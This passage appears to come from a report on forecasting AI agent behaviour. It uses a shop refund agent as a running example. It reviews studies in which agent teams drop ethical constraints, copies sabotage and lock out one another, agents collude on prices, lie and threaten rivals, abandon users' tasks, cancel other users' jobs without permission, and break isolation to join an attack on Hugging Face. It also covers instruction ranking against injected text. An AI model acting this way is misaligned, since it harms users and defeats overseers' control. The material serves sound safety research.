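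Narrow tools can make behaviour easier to predict, because a tool accepts only certain requests, whereas a model can write anything in a conversation. When Xu and colleagues left the order look-up intact, Qwen3-8B's next action was usually almost certain, even though it had 17 to choose from. Removing a tool is more reliable still. As Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, an agent without permission to send email cannot send any, whatever its instructions. They add that such permissions usually ignore what the agent did earlier. Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be fine, but sending an email after reading the database could leak the data.

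Limits on tools also leave the model's own tendencies largely unchanged. In *Mind the GAP*, software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted such calls about as often as before. The study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. A forecast of what the whole system will do can therefore be reassuring even when a forecast of what the model will attempt is not, and the model's attempts matter if the block fails.

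### The refund model gets its tool

The shop repeats its original 10,000 conversations, in which the model agreed to 10 of the 500 requests for a forbidden refund. This time the model has a dummy refund tool that records payments without making them. Suppose the model uses the tool to pay 8 of the 10 customers it agreed to refund before, and also 17 of the 490 it refused. That makes 25 wrong refunds, 2.5 times the old forecast of 10. If the model's reply still refuses the refund in some of those 17 cases, a grader that reads only the replies will miss them.

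With the tool, the model can also make mistakes that were impossible in the chat test. Suppose another 1,000 customers are entitled to a refund, and the model needs six calls per customer to find the order, check it and pay. If each call has a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors are independent, about 0.6% of these cases (1 − 0.999^6) will include an error. That is about six more customers, some of whom may receive the wrong amount or be paid twice.

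| Result from the chat test | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| 5% of customers ask for a forbidden refund | Yes at first, but more may ask once they learn that the assistant pays on the spot |
| The model can explain the 30-day rule | Probably, but this is weak evidence that it will apply the rule when it calls the tool |
| The model refuses 98% of forbidden requests | Not reliably, so the shop has to count payments |
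| The new model refuses more often than the old one | Not reliably, since models with similar refusal rates in chat can behave very differently with tools |
| The model makes no payment errors | The chat test never measured this, because an employee made the payments |

The shop can make one of these forecasts much easier by having the refund tool reject any refund more than 30 days after delivery. As long as the recorded delivery dates are right, late refunds through that tool will fall to zero whichever model the shop uses. The shop should then check the model's other tools, because a model that can't refund a late return may still be able to issue store credit for it.

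## What changes when agents work as a team

The shop next wants to divide the work between two agents built from the same model, one to talk to customers and the other to handle payments and store credit. It has already tested the model as a single agent with tools, but such results often don't carry over to a team, even when the agents serve the same goal. Researchers compared single agents with teams of copies and found large differences, which varied by task and by model.

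### One consultant or a whole firm

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and partner institutes, tested AI agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a consultancy had to answer a client's request. The researchers based these on cases in which American regulators had taken action against a company, so each request had a profitable answer that was probably harmful or illegal. The agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern, and emailed one another while a communications director wrote the proposal. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

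Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for how well it followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents for business value but 2.92 points lower for following the constitution. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got nearly full marks for following the constitution, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that engaged with the request.

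In one scenario, a bank wanted 25% more profit from its loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products. It scored 7 for following the constitution and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend this to regulators, and it scored 2.5 for following the constitution and 5.5 for business value.

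The language models that graded the proposals might simply have given higher scores to cautious language, so the researchers also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know which proposals came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave 0.85 and 0.42. The human ratings support the finding, though with a somewhat smaller gap. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an expert in ethics.

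Results for the other four models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to about 0.3 points in the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap was as large as before. GPT-4.1 scored low both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini showed no general gap either, and its agents often failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published guidelines, they found a gap in only some scenarios.

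Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic scenarios a single agent follows its developer's specification and a team of agents running the same model does not. They do not say that this happens with every model, and the 2.27 points are not an estimate for routine work, because they chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. Their findings still show that a good result for one agent does not guarantee a good result for a team.

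### How a team loses a constraint

When a manager divides a job, each team member gets an instruction for its own part. In the transcripts that Shen and colleagues read, a single agent always had the whole request, but teams tended to lose rules that the manager left out of those instructions. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to project revenue or search the web did only those tasks.

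In a team building a news recommender, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. The ranking looks more like a programming mistake than a decision to put profit first, so some of the measured gap probably reflects poor coordination.

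Members who did object had little effect. When consultants raised concerns by email, colleagues busy with their own tasks didn't reply, and then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that maximised misinformation. The colleague had already written a more balanced method, but approved the plan without mentioning the difference.

Working in a team changed the agents' scores much more than the team's size or lines of communication did. Across 90 randomly generated consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, scores varied only slightly with the lines of communication. In the software tasks, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while teams of two, four and eight all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85. The shop therefore can't assume that a team of two is safe because it is small.

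### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Shen and colleagues also suspected that each agent left safety to the others, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with five Claude models. A project manager split each of the two software tasks into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder.

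In the sepsis task, no program could meet both the safety target and the cost limit on the test set. The instructions were to write a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody else. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In the news task, it was the share of the top 50 articles that were not misinformation.

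The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores were above or below those of single agents. The "with lead" columns are for teams that also had a safety lead and a safety document, and their values come from subtracting published averages.

| Model | Sepsis, ordinary team | Sepsis, with lead and document | News, ordinary team | News, with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
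| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +18 | −14 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the other. A developer who had tested it only on the news task would have concluded that its teams behave much like single agents. Improvement from one model to the next doesn't reliably predict the gap either. The sepsis gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in the earlier study but was 35 points with Opus 4.6, though the two studies organised their teams differently.

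To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did each of these things less often than single agents did. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Statistically adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

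That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, but not proof. The researchers chose which runs used a team, but not which agents ran a test, so something else may have influenced both the testing and the score. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so most of it must have another cause.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having coders review each other's work, using separate reviewers, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some of the more capable models on the sepsis task. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap.

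Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anybody's files, worked better. On average, this safety lead raised the sepsis score by 26 points but the news score by less than 2. Having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work raised the sepsis score by 15 points and the news score by 5. The document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious; it did not make them test more. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. On the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to bring the team above the single agent's score.

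Some of the positive numbers in the table also mean that the remedy went too far. In this task, catching more cases generally means treating more people who don't have sepsis, and a forecaster would need to predict that overtreatment too.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Adding reviewers helps less when they are copies of one model, because copies tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose the shop has three copies of its model check every refund, and each copy misses 10% of the wrong ones. If they miss them independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if half of each copy's misses are cases that every copy misses, at least 5% of all wrong refunds will get through, however many copies check them.

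More generally, let m be the share of errors that each checker misses and s the fraction of those misses that all checkers have in common. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past k checkers is

sm + (1 − sm) × [(1 − s)m / (1 − sm)]^k

With m = 0.1, s = 0.5 and k = 3, this comes to 5.01%. The shop's model made 25 wrong refunds in 10,000 conversations when it had the refund tool. At that rate, it would make 2,500 in a year of a million conversations. Three independent checkers would let through two or three of them, but three with the shared blind spot would let through about 125.

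The shop can test whether two checkers share the blind spot by planting 200 wrong refunds and counting how many both miss. The count would be about 2 if the checkers are independent and about 10 or 11 if they share the blind spot. Each checker's own miss rate is 10% either way, so measuring it would not show the difference.

Measured overlaps can be even larger than in this example. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If n answers have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent answers, so 30 answers from the same model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to about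 1.7 independent ones.

Larger models have the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, supplied only about two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models can also outvote a strong one, so shared errors may not fully explain why the majority vote did worse than the best model.

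Using checkers from different developers should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, which suggests that mixing developers may help less as models improve.

All these calculations assume that the checkers work separately. If each one reads the previous verdicts, their order matters. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents judge invented credit applications one after another. Each agent had a different role, such as risk manager or consumer advocate, and the team was tested in all 24 orders. With a small Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order. With larger models, it still varied by at least 14 percentage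 points. The larger models almost never reversed an earlier agent's mistake. They may have deferred to the earlier agent, or they may have made the same mistake themselves because the agents were copies of the same model. Either way, testing a team in one order gives only weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

### Predicting which design will do best

Teams can also be better or worse at simply getting the job done. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, tried to predict this from features of the model, the task and the team. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

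- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator directs the others and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other.

With nine models and six sets of tasks, this made 260 configurations (one model was no longer available for two of the sets). Every configuration had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

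On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent teams succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents. The average effect of using a team was close to zero. Financial questions split into parts, such as regulatory news and company filings, which agents can research at the same time, but the steps in the planning tasks had to be done in order. To craft one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A team divided the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and used up its budget on messages about steps that were hardly necessary.

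The researchers then fitted an equation to the success rates and tested it on configurations they had held back. Its R² on these was 0.373, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average success rate and 1 is perfect. This means its typical error was only about 21% smaller than the error from guessing the average. Yet it correctly predicted the best of the five designs for 87% of these configurations, compared with 20% for picking at random.

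These two results are compatible, because a forecast can rank the options correctly even if every success rate it predicts is wrong. Suppose it predicts that a single agent will succeed on 50% of tasks, a debating team on 55% and a centralised team on 60%, and the true rates are 25%, 30% and 35%. The order is correct, but every prediction is 25 points too high, perhaps because the new tasks are harder than the old ones. Like a forecast of direction, this forecast would help the shop choose a team, but not decide how many employees it needs to correct the team's mistakes.

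The 87% applies to new combinations of familiar models and tasks. When Kim and colleagues held back a whole set of tasks, the equation predicted success rates poorly. They also tested it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using one of the original task sets, which involves searching the web. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams succeeded on 39 to 44% of tasks, and a centralised or decentralised team was best for each model. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team did worse than a single agent. The equation's ranking of team designs was therefore also unreliable for these models, which were more capable than those used to fit it.

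The detailed measurements of teamwork added little. An equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule matched 94% of 16 combinations of model and task set, but its term in the equation was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for having only six task sets. The shop's single agent already handles most requests correctly, so a reasonable first guess is that a second agent won't raise the success rate by much.

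### From 10 agents to 80

A result for a small team may not hold for a large one. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer and access to a shared forum and code repository. Agents contributed by proposing changes, which the team could merge into the main version.

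As teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents grew, the share of proposed changes they merged fell steeply. At 80 agents, the teams proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and left most of them unmerged, often because changes conflicted. Naming a chief executive or assigning roles in advance made little difference.

Newer models avoided the problem. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes, so a forecaster who had extrapolated from Sonnet 4.6 would have been far too pessimistic about Sonnet 5. Yet every team's game was bad, with incomprehensible controls and a speed at which people could not play. Someone who looked only at the share of merged changes might have thought that the newer teams had succeeded.

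Copies of one model also interfere with each other because they make similar choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

Large teams did better when members didn't depend on each other's work. In a search for security flaws in 15 software projects, 45 cooperating agents based on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. Much of the difference came from where the agents looked, since roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both found more flaws than using either alone.

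All these agents shared a goal and could see the same material. Anthropic also saw groups make bad decisions when each member held different facts, and saw sabotage when members had incompatible tasks.

### Testing the shop's pair

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, in the configuration people will use, because agents that pass individual tests can still fail as a team. To learn what the team contributes, the tester should also keep everything else fixed, which is hard because a bigger team usually produces more work to inspect. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes experiments that vary the number of teammates under fixed task rules and control separately for the amount of material to review.

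The shop can start with the rules its software enforces. If the refund tool rejects late returns, it will reject them from two agents as it did from one. The software doesn't block store credit, however. Suppose that in the test with 500 late returns, the single agent wrongly gave credit to 20 customers. When the shop runs the same 500 through the pair, the first agent passes 60 of them to the second with a note such as "customer unhappy, please credit $40", and the second issues 50 credits. The rate of wrongly issued credits has risen from 4% to 10%, although the model, the customers and the policy are the same.

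The shop then tests each agent separately. Given the delivery date, the second agent refuses all 60. The first can't issue credit, so it makes no errors on its own. The fault is in the note, which leaves out the date. The shop could require the date in every note and make the second agent responsible for checking it, with authority to refuse. It should then run the 500 cases through the pair again, since a fix that worked for another team may not work for this one.

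## What changes when agents with separate goals meet

Both agents so far work for the shop. Suppose some customers start sending their own agents, with instructions to get a refund. The shop agent that handles these requests becomes harder to predict because the customers' agents react to what it does, and their reactions become its next inputs.

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly gives store credit to 2% of customers with a late return when they first ask, and to 10% of those who ask again after a refusal. When customers write for themselves, only one in 20 of those refused asks again, and only once, so about 2.5% get credit in all (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10). A customer's agent can repeat the request with almost no effort. If every customer uses an agent that asks up to ten times, and each repeat has the same 10% chance, the share who get credit rises to 62% (1 − 0.98 × 0.9⁹). The share rises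 because the customers' agents keep asking after a refusal, even though the shop's agent responds to each message as before.

Deployment simulation would miss this because it replays fixed conversations. The shop could tell its agent to ignore repeated requests, but the customers' agents might then try a different argument.

### Three agents, one server

Anthropic tested what happens when agents have incompatible tasks. The researchers told three copies of a model to convert the same Python program on a shared server, each into a different language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

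With every model, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a solution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

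A truce rate of 98% over 120 episodes means that the true rate in this setting is probably at least 94%. But this rate describes only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent won by force and the agents agreed to a truce only later, so a forecaster would have had to predict both the sabotage and the truce.

A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one, the agent working in Rust proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win. The losing agents then gave up their users' tasks.

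More capable models do not necessarily handle conflict more peacefully. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that changes in training can also affect behaviour a good deal. In a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, some Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training, so a forecast based on the previous model would have been wrong.

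### Agents that act too much alike

Agents can also get in one another's way by making the same choice. Of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. A forecaster who had seen that name could have guessed it for every agent and been right 60% of the time. But each line of work needed its own name, so agents that chose this predictably were almost certain to clash.

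In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. A single agent with the system to itself could probably have asked that often without much harm, so testing one agent would have given little warning of the problem.

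Suppose 100 customers' agents each have a 10% chance of checking on a refund in any given hour, and the shop's server fails if more than 40 check at once. On average, 10 will check each hour. If the agents act independently, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the server will almost never fail. If they are copies that all react to the same cue, all 100 will check in one hour out of ten, and the server will fail each time. By the earlier formula for correlated answers, even a correlation of 0.2 makes 100 agents equivalent to about five independent ones, and it raises the standard deviation of the number checking each hour from 3 to about 14. As with the three checkers, testing one agent at a time would not reveal the correlation.

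Similar behaviour can also weaken competition. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise their own profit. In the standard economic model, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Matching discourages price cuts, because a seller that lowers its price gains customers only until the others follow. The shop would not see this if it tested a pricing agent against a fixed list of competitors' prices.

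It is uncertain how far such results apply to real markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of competing agents often use only two sellers and fixed rules of interaction.

Agents that think alike can sometimes coordinate without talking. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation* (2026) examined 8,511 conflicts, mostly cases in which agents had picked the same goal. Agents using several of the seven models tested agreed on a resolution more than 90% of the time without negotiating, but results depended strongly on the model.

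### Groups that follow a simple rule

In some settings, a simple formula can predict a group's behaviour fairly well. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that discussed a question with two possible answers for eight rounds. The question was either a maths problem or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona and a fixed set of friendly and unfriendly contacts, and read only those contacts' latest messages.

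The researchers adapted a formula from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Let F be the number of an agent's friendly contacts who currently say yes minus the number who say no, and let U be the same difference for its unfriendly contacts. The probability that the agent says yes in the next round is

1 / (1 + e^−(aF + bU + g))

where g is the agent's own leaning, and a and b measure the influence of each kind of contact. For Qwen3.5-9B on political statements, a was 1.76 and b was almost 0. If an agent with no leaning has three friendly contacts and two of them say yes, it will say yes about 85% of the time. If all three say yes, it will do so more than 99% of the time. In every model, friendly contacts pulled harder than unfriendly ones pushed, which helps to explain why groups tended towards agreement.

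El and colleagues scored the formula separately on agents that changed their answer and agents that kept it, so always predicting "no change" would score 50 out of 100 for the next round. The formula scored 75 to 86 one round ahead, and 61 to 77 when it had to predict the whole discussion from the opening opinions. On maths problems, its whole-discussion predictions for three of the four models beat those of a simpler rule, in which each agent responds to the group's average opinion, by only 1 to 4 points.

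The formula was better at predicting the mix of outcomes across many groups. The researchers sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The predicted share of each type was off by an average of about 3 percentage points for maths problems and 5 for political statements. As with the shop's refunds, the outcome of a single case was harder to predict than the overall rate. When the researchers repeated a discussion with the same personas, contacts and question, it often ended differently.

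The approach also worked for groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored about 80 when predicting one round ahead and nearly 70 when predicting from the start, so it is not limited to small models or to groups whose agents all use the same model.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these discussions with simpler predictors. Knowing the opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions of that agent in all 16 settings tested, but how much it improved predictions of the group depended on the setting. A forecast of a whole discussion has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, so small errors can grow.

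Itkin gives a standard bound on this growth. Suppose a forecaster puts every agent's chance of saying yes at 50% in every round, when it is really 52%. If the errors do not feed back, the forecast share of yes answers is off by 2 percentage points. For 32 agents choosing independently within each of eight rounds, the bound guarantees only that the same error per agent will put the group forecast off by no more than 32 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but the forecaster has to test the group to find out.

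A good group forecast also depends on measuring the agent in the right surroundings. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that all used the same small model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers presented each situation to the model 200 times and used the answers to predict how far posts would spread.

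The predictions closely matched the full simulations, but only when they included the number of accounts each agent followed. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A forecaster who recorded only the proportion, which was 20% in both cases, would have treated them as the same.

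Even an accurate measurement can leave the outcome uncertain near a tipping point. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights reached about 73% of the agents once roughly 1.6% had shared it at the start. A forecaster who slightly underestimated that starting share could predict that the post would barely spread and be badly wrong.

The agents in both studies had no memory of earlier rounds, could not choose their contacts and did not compete for anything, so the researchers could measure most of what affected each decision. Customers' agents, however, might remember earlier refusals, try another shop or compete for the last item in stock.

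### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that did have something to compete for. In 77 scenarios, several users made requests that drew on the same limited resource. The researchers compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table shows results for two models in three of the four settings.

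| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

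In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Teams consistently did worse than single agents, but the size of the gap varied. In the clinic, the gap also depended on how the information arrived. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 96.8% of the time as a single agent and 92.8% as a team. When the facts arrived over several calls, those rates fell to 92.6% and 56.9%. A developer who had tested only the first case would have expected the team to do almost as well as the single agent.

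Communication did not always help. With the computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could talk and 7% when they couldn't. In the clinic, they succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The clinic's agents shared patient notes and a calendar, so they could exchange information even without direct messages.

The causes of failure differed too. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so a user could not tell from the total score that another user's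 agent might cancel their work.

The personal assistants' main problem seems to have been timing. In 94 to 99% of the episodes in which a team placed the order or booking, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed it, but the message had reached that agent's input in time in only 47 to 67%. The agents would have scored very well on a test of whether they pass on requests, even though many orders ignored those requests.

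The remedies also depended on the setting. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent improved results for teams of every size. For the personal assistants, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than running the episode again. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages did help: 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes then succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's team success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse than a single agent, but a forecaster needs to know the rules under which they will interact.

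### Two weeks without a script

Fixed scenarios show only the behavior their designers made possible. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

One researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, the agents also designed a system for coordinating agents. In another exchange, an agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and published its source code so that the two could compare code.

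Contact between agents could also make them more careful. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests for file access looked like manipulation, and the second agent said it would stop complying. Yet agreement between agents was sometimes weak evidence that they were right. When an email falsely claimed that someone had taken over their owner's accounts, two agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging one of those accounts. Each then treated the other's conclusion as support for its own.

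These cases show what can happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates and encouraged participants to cause trouble. People also started most of the agents' actions. In an early incident, an owner shut down an agent because it seemed stuck in an endless exchange with other agents, but a person had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

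*Physics of Agents* and *Agents of Chaos* are compatible because they address different questions. *Physics of Agents* predicted how often groups would reach each of five predefined outcomes. Nobody had a similar list for the live agents in *Agents of Chaos*, so a forecaster could not have predicted how often an unrequested coordination system would appear.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluators at METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test in which they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson argues that testing a single agent might reveal similar misbehaviour but cannot show how a group will develop.

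The shop can't predict every tactic that customers' agents will try, but it can limit the effect of those tactics. If its software closes each case after two requests and its own agent's response rates stay the same, at most 11.8% of late returns will wrongly get store credit (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), however persistent the customers' agents are. That is still far too many, and a customer's agent might find wording that works better than a plain repeat. The shop could avoid both problems by having the software block store credit for late returns, as it already does with refunds.

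## What changes when instructions and information conflict

The shop's returns policy still rules out every refund after 30 days, but its marketing department has published a holiday policy that allows 60 days for anything bought in December. To allow holiday refunds, the shop has raised its refund tool's limit from 30 days to 60. When a customer asks for a refund on day 40, the model has to choose between the two policies.

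This is a conflict of instructions. In a conflict of facts, the order database might give a delivery date of 3 January and the courier's website 14 January. The shop can settle a conflict of instructions by deciding that one policy outranks the other, but the agent needs evidence to work out when a parcel arrived. The forecaster also has to measure whose instructions the agent follows in the first kind of conflict, and how often it acts on a false statement in the second.

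### The intended ranking

Wallace and colleagues proposed a ranking of instructions in 2024, and many developers now train models to follow a similar one. Instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the agent, come in a system message and rank first. The user's instructions rank second, and text returned by tools ranks last because it should supply information, not orders. An agent that follows this ranking won't let a customer override a shop's rules or let a sentence hidden in a web page redirect it.

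Models follow the ranking unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, most of which contained a conflict. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the operator's instructions in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second. In conflicts with users, compliance was lowest for rules about which tools the model could call, and the shop depends on such rules.

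The ranking cannot settle the shop's problem, because both policies come from the operator.

### Which instruction wins

When a model follows one source over another, it may be responding to who sent the instruction, where the instruction appears in the input, or a label such as "operator policy". *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates these possible causes. Its benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the names of data fields. This lets a program identify which instruction the model followed. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied only how they delivered the instructions. They ran 14 open-weight models, most of them with and without written reasoning, and scored 1,887,356 replies.

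The table gives ranges across the configurations in each model family. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight models. Each figure is a share of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| How often this instruction won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
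| Operator's line at the start, against a later line from another source | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When two conflicting lines appeared in a single message, agents favored the first in every configuration. When the lines appeared in separate messages, that preference weakened, and in most configurations agents favored the later line. A developer who tested two contradictory rules in one prompt could therefore wrongly predict which rule a deployed agent would follow when it received them in separate messages.

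Models treated two conflicting lines in the system message as they did two in any other message, following the first 64 to 89% of the time. If the shop's scaffold puts both policies in the system message, the agent will probably follow the one listed first, whichever department wrote it.

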